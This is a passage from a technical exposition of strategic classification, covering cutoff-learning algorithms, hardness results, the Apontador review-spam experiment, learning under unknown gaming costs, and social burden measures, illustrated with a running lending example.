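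R(H) is the Rademacher complexity of H for m examples. It measures how closely, on average, the best-fitting member of H agrees with labels assigned to the examples by coin flips. It is near 1 if H can fit any labeling, and falls to 0 as m grows if H is simple enough to learn.

It is strange at first that H should matter at all, when the algorithm only ever picks a cutoff. It matters because the theorem covers every labelling in H at once. Hardt and colleagues imagine a school board that collects data on students to predict academic success, later uses the same data to find good student-athletes, and finally makes them public for other schools to predict whatever they like. With enough different labellings, the sample will be misleading for one of them just by chance. A decision-maker with a single purpose doesn't have this problem. H then contains only one labelling, R(H) is 0, and the first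 term drops out. This is Corollary 2.4:

2√(ln(m + 1)/m) + √(ln(2/δ)/(8m)) ≤ ε/8

For a loss of at most 10 percentage points (ε = 0.1) with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this works out to about 395,000 examples, more than most schools have. Far fewer will often be enough, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary and has to hold for the worst possible population.

The proof needs only the fact that, if the condition holds, the error rate on the sample is within ε/2 of the true error rate for every cutoff simultaneously. The sample can then understate the chosen cutoff's error rate by at most ε/2 and overstate the best cutoff's by at most ε/2, so the true error rate of the chosen cutoff is at most ε higher than that of the best one.

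Sundaram and colleagues get a simpler bound from the VC dimension, which measures the flexibility of a set of rules by the largest number of points they can label in every possible way. They apply it to the labels the rules produce after agents game them. If two agents have different credit, a cutoff can accept both, neither, or only the one with more credit, but never only the one with less. No two points can therefore get all four labellings, so the dimension is at most 1, even if the decision-maker starts with every possible rule. It is at most 2 if agents differ in how much they want acceptance and some prefer rejection. The number of examples needed is then at most a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², where d is this dimension. Their result also holds when people with the same features can have different true labels, as in the running example.

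*Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian, 2024) extends the method to populations with several groups, each with its own separable cost. A single number no longer describes an agent's position, and the problem has one dimension per group. The algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of groups, so the algorithm is practical only when there are few.

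These results depend on the form of the cost. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) constructs a very simple set of rules that becomes impossible to learn from any number of examples once agents can game them, even with simple costs.

### Why hard concepts become easy

Some labellings can be learned in principle but take too much computation to learn in practice. Suppose a cipher with a secret key turned each person's features into a label. A modest number of examples would identify the key, but finding it could take longer than the age of the universe. Algorithm 1 still comes within ε of the strategic maximum for this labelling, as quickly as for any other. Hardt and colleagues call this surprising and explain it by saying that the agents' changes "smooth out" the difficulty.

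Someone who knew the key could write a rule that was perfect as long as nobody gamed it. Once agents respond, that rule would accept everyone above some level of credit, just like every other rule. Knowing the key would help only in choosing the level, and the examples already suffice for that. So the algorithm can match the best anyone could achieve without learning the hard concept, because gaming lowers the best achievable accuracy to that of a cutoff, which is easy to learn.

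Algorithm 1 can meet its guarantee and still be useless, because even the best classifier may do very poorly under gaming. Suppose, unrealistically, that children do well at school exactly when their home has an odd number of books. Without gaming, the school could be right every time. With gaming, a family with an even number of books buys one more. The best rule is then a cutoff on the number of books. If odd and even numbers are equally common, any cutoff lets in about as many homes of each kind, so the school will be right about half the time.

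Less contrived cases can have the same problem as the earlier test that had no score of 2. If raising a score in the running example cost 1.25 per unit instead of 5, applicants could raise their scores by up to 0.8. An effective cutoff of 0.5 would then require a published cutoff of 1.3, but scores only go up to 1. The highest possible cutoff, 1, admits everyone who started at 0.2 or above, and accuracy is 0.66.

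This also happens with costs that aren't separable. In *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025) study costs equal to the straight-line distance an agent moves. If a rule rejects a small pocket of points in the middle of a region it accepts, everyone in the pocket can move just outside it and be accepted, so the rule has the same effect as one without the pocket. A neural network can normally approximate a boundary of any shape, but they show that it loses this ability once agents respond.

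The decision-maker can estimate the classifier's error rate in advance, because with enough examples for the theorem to apply, the rate that Algorithm 1 calculates for its chosen cutoff is within ε/2 of the true one. If the calculated rate is close to a half, the school needs different features, or features that cost more to fake.

### The Apontador experiment

Hardt and colleagues tried the algorithm on reviews from Apontador, the Brazilian site whose costs of gaming they had guessed at. The data come from Costa, Merschmann and colleagues (2014), who in *Pollution, bad-mouthing, and local marketing* sorted spam on the site into the three types in their title. Hardt and colleagues treated all three as simply spam. They had 7,076 reviews, half of them spam, and kept the 15 features out of 60 that earlier work had found best at telling the two apart. The full list of costs, per standard deviation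 of change, was:

| Costly change | Features | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | reviews of the place, the place's rating, email addresses, contact details, links, phone numbers, digits | 1 |
| Increase | followers, ratio of followers to accounts followed, and two text scores (SentiStrength and Combined-method) | 1 |
| Increase | words, distinct words, capital letters, reviews posted by the user | 0.1 |

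Changes in the opposite direction subtract from the total cost, as in any truncated linear cost. A low place rating is costly for a spammer because fewer people look at badly rated places.

With a linear cost, these 15 guesses are also the weights of the classifier, and the 7,076 reviews determine only its cutoff. The rule counts links and phone numbers against a review, counts followers in its favour, and nearly ignores its length. It can separate spam from honest reviews only because the features that spammers find costly to give up are also signs of spam.

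The comparison was with a linear support vector machine, which chooses its weights to fit the data and takes no account of gaming. If the assumed costs were exactly right, Hardt and colleagues note, the support vector machine would do very badly. To make the test fairer, they let the simulated spammers respond according to a different cost from the one they gave the algorithm:

true cost = (1 − ε) × (linear cost) + ε × (squared distance)

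Here ε is the share of the cost that isn't separable, not the ε in the theorem. They also added random noise to the 15 coefficients before giving them to the algorithm. In one set of runs, the angle between the assumed and true coefficient vectors was about 23 degrees. They varied the amount of gaming by scaling the costs so that a spammer would move a chosen number of standard deviations in the costly direction. Their algorithm was more accurate than the support vector machine even with a small amount of gaming and considerable errors in the assumed cost.

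The experiments simulated gaming by using a formula to change the features of old reviews, then running the classifiers on the results. This is a fair way to test the algorithm under its own assumptions on realistic data, and to see how it handles two particular kinds of error. It can't show that spammers have anything like these costs, or that they would find the best response. The formula can also produce reviews that nobody could write, for example by removing a phone number but leaving the number of digits unchanged. And the original reviews may already have been gamed, since spammers have reason to disguise their posts. Almost a decade later, *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) still calls it an open question how well the best-response model fits reality.

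The squared distance in the true cost also makes a classifier less sensitive to small errors in its weights, as Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) explain in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*. Under a purely linear cost, a classifier accepts everybody if its weights are even slightly out of proportion to the true costs of the marks. If the university estimated the cost of an essay mark at 0.11 instead of 0.10, and so used weights of 30 and 11, an applicant could swap one test mark for three essay marks at no cost and raise her total by 33 − 30 = 3. With no limits on the marks, she could repeat the swap until she got in. The squared distance makes such swaps costly. Without it, the noise in Hardt and colleagues' coefficients would have ruined both their own classifier and the support vector machine.

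Levanon and Rosenfeld repeated the experiment with their own code. A classifier that ignores gaming was right 81% of the time when nobody gamed and about 54% of the time when the simulated spammers did, where guessing would give 50%. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm was right about 69% of the time when the true cost was almost entirely linear, but its accuracy fell quickly to 50% as squared distance made up more of the cost. Levanon and Rosenfeld's own method, which trains on simulated responses to the true cost, reached about 80% once squared distance had a share of 0.2 or more.

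The algorithm does much worse in these results than in the original ones. Part of the difference may come from the set-up, because Levanon and Rosenfeld divided every feature by the square root of 15. This lowers the cost of making the same change to a review unless the cost coefficients rise to match, so their spammers may have been gaming far more. Their method also had the advantage of being given the true cost, and the size of its lead suggests that using the right form of cost matters a great deal.

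Hardt and colleagues' original rule does not account for how well features predict. As a partial remedy, they mixed the support vector machine's weights into the assumed costs, in proportions of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, and let Algorithm 1 choose the cutoff as before. The mixture was more accurate than the original rule for a good range of settings. At 100%, this amounts to keeping an existing classifier and moving only its cutoff, which is easy for an organisation that already has one. Diana and colleagues use the same shortcut in their experiments, with distance costs. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld note that the shortcut is exactly right for a linear classifier and a straight-line distance cost. The best rule is then the one that would be best without gaming, with its boundary moved back by the greatest distance an agent would be willing to move.

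## What to do when the cost is not separable or not known

When agents disagree about which accepted point has the lowest cost, a single cutoff may not be enough, and the best rule may take too long to compute or too many examples to learn. A decision-maker who doesn't know the cost also can't predict which agents will move.

### Several separable costs at once

Suppose applicants to the university can hire one of two tutors. The test tutor charges 0.10 for each extra test mark and 0.30 for each extra essay mark, and the essay tutor charges the reverse. Acceptance is worth 1. Each tutor's bill is a truncated linear cost, and applicants hire whichever tutor gets them in for less, so they pay the smaller of two separable costs.

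Hardt and colleagues extend their method to any cost that is the minimum of k separable costs. The best rule then has k cutoffs, one for each cost, and accepts a point only if it clears them all. The reason is the same as for one cost. With two tutors, for example, any rule can be replaced by one that accepts every point priced at or above the lowest accepted price on both tutors' lists, and the same applicants will get in.

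Say the university sets both cutoffs at 2.40. Marks of 6 and 6 are worth exactly that on either list.

| Original marks (test, essay) | Test tutor's bill | Essay tutor's bill | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 | 0.90 | 1.10 | hires the test tutor, accepted |
| 4, 3 | 1.10 | 0.90 | hires the essay tutor, accepted |
| 3, 3 | 1.20 | 1.20 | stays, rejected |

The marks an applicant presents must clear both cutoffs, but one affordable tutor is enough to get there.

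Algorithm 2 finds the cutoffs. It takes m + 1 candidates for each cost from the m examples, just as Algorithm 1 does, tries every combination, and publishes the one with the fewest mistakes. (The printed algorithm counts an applicant as admitted only if every cost lets them in. The proof has the right condition, which is that one is enough.)

Hardt and colleagues put the running time at order m to the power k, where m is the number of examples and k is the number of costs. With 7,000 examples, there are about 49 million combinations for two costs, 343 billion for three and 1.7 × 10^19 for five. The number of examples needed grows much more slowly with k. In the earlier condition for a single true labelling, ln(m + 1) becomes k ln(m + 1). For a loss of at most 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, two costs need about 789,000 examples, compared with 395,000 for one.

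Every cost on a finite population is a minimum of separable costs. To construct them, give each pair of points a separable cost that assigns the move between them its true cost and adds a prohibitive penalty to any other move. Agents will then always use the cost made for their move. But a test with 20 possible scores would need up to 400 such costs, and 7,000 to the power 400 is too large to be feasible.

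If the cost is a metric, Hardt and colleagues need fewer separable costs. They choose landmark points so that everyone is within a small distance ε of one, and approximate the cost of each move by the cost of going via the landmarks. This overstates the true cost by at most 4ε. Their construction still uses one separable cost for each ordered pair of landmarks, so ten landmarks require 100.

### Why the general problem is hard

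A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this obstacle entirely. Hardt and colleagues prove that, for general costs, getting very close to the best possible accuracy is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. A fast algorithm for it would prove that P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

The proof uses only two distances between different points, 1.5 and 2.5. These distances always form a metric, because a detour through a third point has length at least 3. Acceptance is worth 2, so agents will move 1.5 but not 2.5. The decision-maker can therefore replace the distances with a graph that links any two points 1.5 apart. Accepting a point admits everyone at that point and everyone at the points linked to it.

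Here is a small graph of this kind, with 172 people:

| Point | People | Qualified? | Linked to |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 20 | yes | Q1, R |
| P2 | 20 | yes | Q2, R |
| Q1 | 1 | no | P1, L |
| Q2 | 1 | no | P2, L |
| L | 30 | no | Q1, Q2 |
| R | 100 | no | P1, P2 |

Rejecting everyone classifies 132 people correctly. Accepting P1 would let in the 100 unqualified people at R, so the decision-maker has to admit the qualified people another way. Accepting Q1 admits the 20 qualified people at P1, but also the 30 unqualified people at L and the one at Q1, which lowers the number of correct decisions to 121. Accepting only Q2 also gives 121. Accepting both gives 140, because the 30 errors at L are counted only once. The value of accepting a point therefore depends on which other points the rule accepts, and with many points there are too many combinations to check.

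The proof joins such pieces into a graph whose best rule solves a logic puzzle called 3SAT. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each with three statements such as "a is true" or "b is false". Solving it means picking one statement from every clause so that no two contradict each other. The graph has an L point for every statement in every clause and a P point for every pair of clauses. It also has a Q point for every two statements from different clauses that don't contradict each other, which is linked to the P point for their clauses and to their own L points. As before, a crowded R point means that accepting the P points directly would cause too many errors.

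With three clauses, we can put 60 qualified people at each P point, 50 unqualified people at each L point and one person at each Q point. Admitting all three P points gains 180 correct decisions. If the puzzle has a solution, the decision-maker can do this with three Q points that link to only three L points, which loses 150 + 3 = 153. If it has no solution, admitting all three P points also admits at least four L points, and the loss is over 200. Admitting only one or two of the P points also loses more than it gains. So some rule does better than rejecting everyone exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

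The theorem applies even if every member of the population is equally likely to be drawn and the decision-maker knows every true label. It rules out a fast method that always gets within 1/N^η of the best accuracy, where N is the size of the population and η is any positive constant. For a million people and η = 1/2, that margin is 0.1 percentage points.

This is a weaker obstacle than it sounds, because the reward for solving the puzzle is tiny in the proof's own graphs. With 100 clauses, it is about one extra correct decision per 50,000 people, so a school that rejected everyone would be almost as accurate as possible. The theorem does not settle whether a fast method could always get within, say, one percentage point of the best possible accuracy, or whether the populations that schools and banks face are easier. It is also unknown whether the running time for k separable costs has to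 grow exponentially with k, though Hardt and colleagues suspect that it does.

### Settling for a local optimum or a stable rule

When the best rule cannot be found, a natural fallback is local search, which changes the decision at one point at a time for as long as accuracy improves. In the six-point graph, a search that starts by rejecting everyone stops immediately because accepting any single point lowers accuracy, even though accepting Q1 and Q2 together would raise it.

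Even reaching such a stopping point can take too long. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding one is PLS-hard, again even for metric costs and known labels. PLS is a class of problems where it is easy to check whether a solution has a better neighbour, but reaching a solution that has no better neighbour may take a huge number of steps. Their proof encodes the problem of dividing a network into two sides so that moving any single node to the other side would not increase the total weight of the links between the sides. The nodes on one side correspond to points that the rule accepts.

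A decision-maker could also keep retraining until the rule is the best one for the data it produces. Such a stable rule corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, not a Stackelberg equilibrium, so it may be less accurate than the best rule to commit to. Anagnostides and colleagues study how hard it is to find stable rules in performative prediction generally. Their result depends on ρ, a bound on how strongly a change in the rule feeds back, through the data, into the next rule. If ρ is below 1, retraining converges to a stable rule. If ρ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable rule can be as hard as finding Nash equilibria in arbitrary games, for which nobody has a fast method.

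That result doesn't automatically carry over to strategic classification, which has more structure. Anagnostides and colleagues prove a similar result for a version where the decision-maker also influences the costs, for example through audits and penalties. The question is still open for the standard game, which they suspect is easier.

### How gaming changes the number of examples needed

Linear rules compare a weighted sum of features with a cutoff. Sundaram and colleagues find cases where a few examples contain enough information to choose such a rule but computing it is hard, and cases where computing it is easy but a few examples are not enough.

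If everyone has the same cost and it is a norm, such as straight-line distance, gaming hardly affects the number of examples needed to learn a classifier. The VC dimension of linear rules on d features is d + 1 with or without gaming. If each person has their own norm, the VC dimension can be infinite with only two features, and then no number of examples is enough.

To prove this, Sundaram and colleagues place n people at nearly the same point and give each a differently shaped set of moves worth making. They assign a direction to every pattern of acceptances and rejections, and only the people accepted in that pattern can move far in that direction. A line placed at the right distance in that direction then accepts exactly those people, so linear rules can produce every pattern, for any n.

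The computational results cover the case where some linear rule makes no mistakes on the sample, since finding the best linear rule is otherwise NP-hard even without gaming. If all agents' costs are based on the same norm, a perfect rule can be found quickly when every unqualified agent wants acceptance at least as much as every qualified one. The standard game satisfies this condition because everyone wants acceptance equally. If some qualified agents want it more, the number of examples needed stays about the same, but finding the rule can become NP-hard. If costs instead differ from person to person and everyone wants the opposite of their true label, as attackers might, a rule that fits the sample can be found quickly but may fail on new people.

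Gaming can make learning impossible even without personal costs. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* gives an example with one feature and the same reach for everyone. Three people have scores of 1.333, 2.333 and 3.333, and each can move up or down by a third. Each subset of the three has its own rule, which accepts one score within reach of each member. The digits after the decimal point identify the subset, so the rule for persons 1 and 3 accepts only 1.101 and 3.101, and the rule for all three accepts only 1.111, 2.111 and 3.111.

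No two rules accept the same score, so the VC dimension is 1 without gaming. With gaming, each rule admits exactly the people in its subset, so the rules produce all eight patterns on these three people. Using more decimal places extends the construction to more people, and the full construction has infinite VC dimension with gaming, however short the distance people can move.

Nobody would publish a rule like that, and a condition in the paper excludes it. Suppose one fixed formula with a limited number of adjustable constants describes all the rules, and another formula describes which moves agents can make. If both use only arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms, the rules remain learnable under gaming. The condition covers linear and polynomial rules, decision trees of limited depth, neural networks with common activation functions, and most of the usual distances. It doesn't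 cover moves that depend on an endlessly repeating pattern. The general theorem leaves unspecified a constant in the number of examples needed, so a school could not use it to decide how much data to collect.

### Learning from repeated decisions

All of these results assume that the decision-maker knows the cost. If it doesn't, it can publish a rule, see what people do, and adjust. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) studies this for a decision-maker that faces one agent per round. Each agent has its own original features and cost, but the decision-maker sees only the features that the agent presents and, afterwards, the true label.

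The measure of success is Stackelberg regret, which is the decision-maker's total loss minus the total loss the best fixed rule in hindsight would have had, given that the same agents would have responded differently to that rule.

The running example shows why the allowance matters. Suppose a lender keeps publishing a cutoff of 0.5. In its records, a cutoff of 0.51 appears to raise accuracy from 0.71 to 0.75, because it would reject everyone who moved to exactly 0.5. But if the lender had published 0.51, applicants would have moved to 0.51 instead, and accuracy would have been only 0.714. Stackelberg regret evaluates each cutoff by the accuracy it would have had if published, so it correctly identifies 0.7 as the best.

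Dong and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret after n rounds is at most of order √d × n^(3/4), where d is the number of features. If nobody games, the bound is of order √n. To halve the average regret per round, the decision-maker therefore needs about 16 times as many rounds with gaming and 4 times as many without.

If an agent doesn't game, the decision-maker can calculate how a slightly different rule would have done, but if the agent games, the decision-maker learns only how the published rule did. The algorithm therefore adds a small random change to each rule it publishes and uses the resulting losses to estimate which way to adjust the rule.

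The guarantee also depends on a different model of agents, in which only unqualified agents game, as in spam filtering, and they want as high a score as possible, whether or not it gets them accepted. The cost has to grow faster than linearly with the distance, as squared distance does. The decision-maker must also learn everyone's true label, but a bank never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid.

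Without such structure, a decision-maker who doesn't know the cost can make many more mistakes. Shao, Blum and Montasser (2023), in *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation*, give each agent a personal set of possible moves that the decision-maker doesn't know. They bound the number of mistakes when each agent can move up to a personal distance in any direction. For other kinds of moves, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of candidate rules, even if the decision-maker sees everyone's features before and after the change. Without gaming, if one of 1,000 candidate rules is perfect, a decision-maker who follows the majority of the rules that have not yet failed makes at most about ten mistakes.

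Gaming can hide information even when the cost is known. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) assumes that the decision-maker knows which moves are possible but sees only the features agents present. In one example, each candidate rule accepts a single point, and the same unqualified agent keeps returning. The agent can reach every accepted point except one, so only one rule keeps it out. Each time the decision-maker tries a wrong rule, the agent moves to the accepted point, and the decision-maker learns only that this rule was wrong. If the decision-maker tries 1,000 rules in random order, it makes about 500 mistakes on average before finding the right one.

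The learner could find out sooner which point the agent can't reach by accepting everyone once, because the agent would then have no reason to move and would show its original features. Hutton and colleagues use this idea in their algorithm. Over T rounds with n candidate rules, one of them perfect, it accepts everyone in a random share √(ln n / T) of rounds, and otherwise picks at random from the rules it has not yet eliminated. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 rounds, it accepts everyone about 263 times and makes at most about 520 mistakes on average. If no rule is perfect, a related algorithm has regret of order √(T log n), the same as without gaming. The best earlier bound grew roughly as T^(3/4).

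A spam filter could let everything through 263 times in 10,000, but it is harder to imagine a bank lending to every applicant on randomly chosen days. The algorithm also has to show each agent the rule it has drawn before the agent responds. It needs to know which moves are possible, so the result of Shao and colleagues for unknown moves still applies.

### Committing once without knowing the cost

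Some decision-makers can't experiment with different rules. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) mentions financial regulation, where trying several rules may be too costly, and educational testing, where experiments may be unethical. The paper studies how to choose a single linear rule when the cost is based on a norm but its exact form is unknown.

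Using a best guess of the cost can lead to large errors. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove this for any two such costs that weight the features differently, however slightly. They show that there is a population where each cost has a rule that makes no mistakes, but every perfect rule for one of the costs is wrong at least half the time under the other.

That population is tailored to the error in the guess, so they also consider a more ordinary one, in which half the people are qualified and each group's features follow a bell curve. If the two groups' averages are four standard deviations apart, a decision-maker who knows the cost can be right 97.7% of the time. By their formula, accuracy falls to 92.0% if the decision-maker misjudges how far agents will move by one standard deviation, and to 75.0% if the error is two.

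Errors in the estimated cost matter most for features that are easy to change. An agent willing to bear a total cost of 1 can move a feature by 1 unit if it costs 1 per unit. A decision-maker that believes the cost is 1.01 underestimates this move by about 0.01 units. If the feature costs 0.01 per unit and the decision-maker believes it costs 0.02, it expects a move of 50 units when the agent can move 100. With many features, small errors like these can add up.

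It may seem safer to assume that gaming is cheap and set a high cutoff. But a cutoff that is too high shuts out qualified people who can't afford to reach it. In the running example, suppose the lender knows only that raising a score costs between 2.5 and 10 per unit, so applicants will raise their scores by somewhere between 0.4 and 0.1. The table shows its accuracy for four cutoffs:

| Published cutoff | If the cost is 2.5 | If the cost is 5 | If the cost is 10 |
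|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (best if the cost is 10) | 0.660 | 0.740 | 0.750 |
| 0.70 (best if the cost is 5) | 0.710 | 0.750 | 0.740 |
| 0.75 | 0.728 | 0.748 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 (best if the cost is 2.5) | 0.750 | 0.710 | 0.660 |

The cutoff that guards most against gaming, 0.90, has as bad a worst case as the one that guards least. A cutoff of 0.75 gives the lender the best guarantee, keeping its result within about 2 percentage points of what it could achieve if it knew the cost.

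Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld do the same for linear rules with many features. The decision-maker specifies a set of plausible costs, and their algorithm looks for the rule with the lowest worst-case loss over those costs. At each step, it finds the cost that gives the current rule the highest loss, then adjusts the rule to reduce its loss under that cost. The loss is a smoother substitute for the number of mistakes, with a penalty for rules that are easy to game. With enough steps and examples, the error rate under any cost in the set will, with high probability, be at most slightly above the lowest worst-case loss that any rule can achieve. That loss can be well above the lowest achievable error rate, so the guarantee may be loose.

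The true cost also has to be in the set, which tempts the decision-maker to make the set wide. In the running example, if the lender extends its range down to a cost of 1.25 per unit, its best cutoff rises to 0.95 and the accuracy it can guarantee falls from 0.728 to 0.628. If the cost then turns out to be 5, accuracy is 0.688, compared with 0.75 for a lender that knew the cost.

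## Measuring what a classifier costs the people it judges

A lender that chooses its cutoff by accuracy alone ignores what applicants spend to reach it. In the running example, a cutoff of 0.7 makes the fewest mistakes, but an applicant who starts at 0.5 must spend as much as the loan is worth to them to qualify. To decide whether the extra accuracy justifies this spending, the lender needs a measure of what the rule costs applicants.

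### Social burden

Milli and colleagues define an agent's individual burden as the minimum cost of being accepted, which is zero if the rule already accepts them. The social burden of a rule is the average individual burden of qualified agents.

Suppose three qualified applicants have scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the cutoff is 0.7, and raising a score costs 5 per unit. To reach the cutoff, they would have to pay 1.50, 0.50 and nothing, so the social burden is the average, 0.67. The first applicant will not pay 1.50 for a loan worth 1, but the social burden includes the 1.50 anyway.

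Milli and colleagues leave unqualified agents out of the measure because defaulting on a loan can do a borrower lasting harm, so it is unclear whether easier acceptance would benefit them. This reason comes from outside the model, in which acceptance is worth as much to unqualified agents as to qualified ones.

### Outcome-monotonic costs

How burden changes with the rule depends on the form of the cost. Milli and colleagues assume that it is outcome monotonic, which means three things:

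- a move costs something if it raises the agent's outcome likelihood, and nothing otherwise
- reaching a given higher likelihood costs less for agents who start closer to it
- from a given starting point, reaching a higher likelihood costs more

The cost of changing features therefore depends only on the likelihoods before and after the change. Two applicants with the same chance of repaying face the same costs, and an applicant faces the same cost to reach any two sets of features that imply the same chance. This is plausible with a single credit score, because the chance of repayment rises with the score.

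The assumption that costs are outcome monotonic is less plausible when some signs of quality are easier to fake than others. Milli and colleagues mention a social network that ranks pages, where the number of likes may be a good predictor but is easy to inflate. If buying likes is the cheapest way to reach a given likelihood, the cost is not outcome monotonic, and their theorem doesn't apply.

### Why accuracy comes at the expense of qualified agents

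The theorem says that as the cutoff rises, accuracy increases up to the Stackelberg cutoff and then decreases, while social burden never decreases. The proof can go as follows:

1. As with separable costs, every rule admits the same agents as some cutoff, here a cutoff on outcome likelihood. The burden is the same too, because the lowest accepted likelihood doesn't change. So we need to consider only cutoffs.
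2. When the cutoff rises, nobody new gets in. The agents who drop out are those with the lowest likelihoods among the ones who were getting in.
3. Losing an agent with a likelihood below 0.5 raises expected accuracy, because that agent is probably unqualified. Losing one with a likelihood above 0.5 lowers it. Since agents drop out in order of likelihood, accuracy first rises and then falls.
4. A published cutoff of 0.5 admits everyone who starts at 0.5 or above, and perhaps some agents below 0.5 who game. So accuracy peaks at a cutoff of 0.5 or higher.
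5. A higher cutoff never makes acceptance cheaper for anyone, so the average cost for qualified agents can't fall.
6. If two cutoffs differ in accuracy, some agents get in under the lower one but not under the higher one, so the higher one must be more expensive for them to reach. Some of these agents are qualified, because the theorem assumes that everyone has at least a small chance of being so. The higher cutoff therefore has a strictly higher burden.

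A decision-maker who wants more accuracy than the unadjusted cutoff provides must therefore raise the cutoff above 0.5, which always increases the burden on qualified agents.

The proof also gives a simple formula for the Stackelberg cutoff. Accuracy is highest when the rule accepts exactly the agents with a likelihood of at least 0.5, so the best cutoff is the highest one that an agent starting at 0.5 would still find worth reaching. Agents who start higher can reach it at a lower cost, while for those who start lower the cost would exceed the value of acceptance.

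In the running example, this agent will accept a cost of up to 1, so 5 × (t − 0.5) = 1 and t = 0.7. If a loan were worth 2 to applicants, the cutoff would be 0.9. The formula assumes that costs change continuously and that every likelihood from 0 to 1 occurs in the population. It doesn't depend on how many applicants have each score, so a lender could set the best cutoff without knowing how many people it will burden.

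### What four points of accuracy cost

Half of all applicants in the running example are qualified, and high scorers are more likely to be among them. The scores of qualified applicants therefore have density 2x instead of 1. An applicant with a score x below the cutoff t would have to pay 5(t − x), so

social burden = ∫₀ᵗ 5(t − x) · 2x dx = 5t³/3

The burden nearly triples, from 0.21 at the unadjusted cutoff of 0.5 to 0.57 at the Stackelberg cutoff of 0.7, while accuracy rises from 0.71 to 0.75.

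In a group of 1,000 applicants, the higher cutoff shuts out the 200 who start between 0.3 and 0.5. Of these, 120 are unqualified and 80 are qualified, so the lender makes a net 40 more correct decisions. The total burden on the 500 qualified applicants rises from 104 at the lower cutoff to 286 at the higher one, where 1 is the value of a loan to an applicant. This is an increase of about 4.5 for each extra correct decision.

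### Other ways to count the cost

Social burden is only one possible measure. The lender could add up what applicants actually spend, as some economists do. In *Score-based mechanisms* (2024), for example, the designer's payoff can include what agents lose by falsifying their scores. Milli and colleagues also consider social utility, which is the average qualified agent's gain from acceptance minus what they spend.

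| Measure | Cutoff 0.5 | Cutoff 0.6 | Cutoff 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Social burden | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Spending per applicant | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Spending per qualified applicant | 0.073 | 0.093 | 0.113 |
| Net utility per qualified applicant | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

Total spending stays the same because a fifth of applicants game at each of these cutoffs, and they spend 0.5 each on average. But the share of them who are qualified rises from 40% at a cutoff of 0.5 to 60% at 0.7. Raising the cutoff therefore moves spending from unqualified applicants to qualified ones, and a lender that looked only at the total would miss the added spending by qualified applicants that comes with the extra accuracy.

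Spending is a poor measure on its own, even if it covers only qualified applicants. If a lender rejects everyone, applicants spend nothing, but those who would repay a loan can't get one. Social burden avoids this flaw because it becomes infinite when no change of features would get a qualified applicant accepted.

Net utility reflects both spending and rejection. For 1,000 applicants, raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the total net utility of the qualified by 100. The 80 qualified applicants who lose their loans account for 43 of this, which was their net gain under the lower cutoff. The other 57 is new spending by qualified applicants who start between 0.5 and 0.7.

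The measured harm of greater accuracy therefore depends on the measure chosen. For each extra correct decision, qualified applicants' spending rises by 0.5, their net utility falls by 2.5, and their burden rises by 4.5. If unqualified applicants count too, the loss in net utility is 5 per extra correct decision, because together they lose another 100.

Milli and colleagues point out that their theorem also holds for social utility, which never increases as the cutoff rises. The trade-off therefore exists whether one measures social burden or social utility, but its size depends on which measure is used.

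### Counting costs that nobody would pay

Rational agents never incur a cost greater than the value of acceptance, but social burden includes costs well above that value. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, call these costs theoretical. In the running example, a qualified applicant with a score of 0.1 adds 3 to the total burden at a cutoff of 0.7, although they would leave their score unchanged and incur no cost. About 80% of the burden at that cutoff comes from qualified applicants like this one, who are not accepted.

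Milli and colleagues reply that this makes social burden independent of how people behave, since it depends only on the rule and the costs. They doubt that real people play their best responses, and social utility measures what it is meant to only if people do.

Ebrahimi and colleagues provide some support for this reply. They compare rational agents with agents who misperceive the rule, and let the decision-maker adjust its classifier to whichever kind it faces. In some cases, qualified agents are better off with the misperception than without it. A lender that assumed rational agents when calculating social utility could therefore misjudge how well off its applicants are.

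But the same independence means social burden can miss real harm. If nervous applicants who are already above the cutoff pay for coaching, they are worse off but the burden is unchanged. The measure also needs costs that are hard to observe. A lender may find out what applicants pay to raise a score by 0.2, but if nobody pays to raise one by 0.6, the lender has to guess that cost.

Including these costs can reverse a comparison. Suppose the lender switches to a score that is harder to manipulate, so that raising it costs 10 per unit instead of 5. Applicants can now raise their scores by only 0.1, and the best cutoff falls to 0.6.

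| | Cost 5, cutoff 0.7 | Cost 10, cutoff 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants admitted | 0.5 and above | 0.5 and above |
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Social burden | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Spending per qualified applicant | 0.113 | 0.053 |
| Net utility per qualified applicant | 0.64 | 0.70 |

The same people get loans under both scores, and nobody incurs a higher cost under the second. An applicant who starts at 0.65 incurs a cost of 0.25 under the first score and none under the second. Yet the social burden is higher under the second score, because lifting the rejected applicants to the cutoff would cost more, even though none of them will attempt it under either score.

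A simple remedy is to cap each agent's burden at 1, the value of acceptance. Each accepted agent then adds the cost it incurs, and each rejected agent adds 1 for the loan it misses. At a cutoff of 0.7 and a cost of 5, the capped burden is 0.113 + 0.25 = 0.363, which is 1 minus the net utility of 0.637. For rational agents, uncapped burden and net utility therefore differ only in how they treat costs above the value of acceptance. Uncapped burden is reasonable for comparing cutoffs on one score, but net utility is better for comparing scores with different costs.

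### Choosing a cutoff between the extremes

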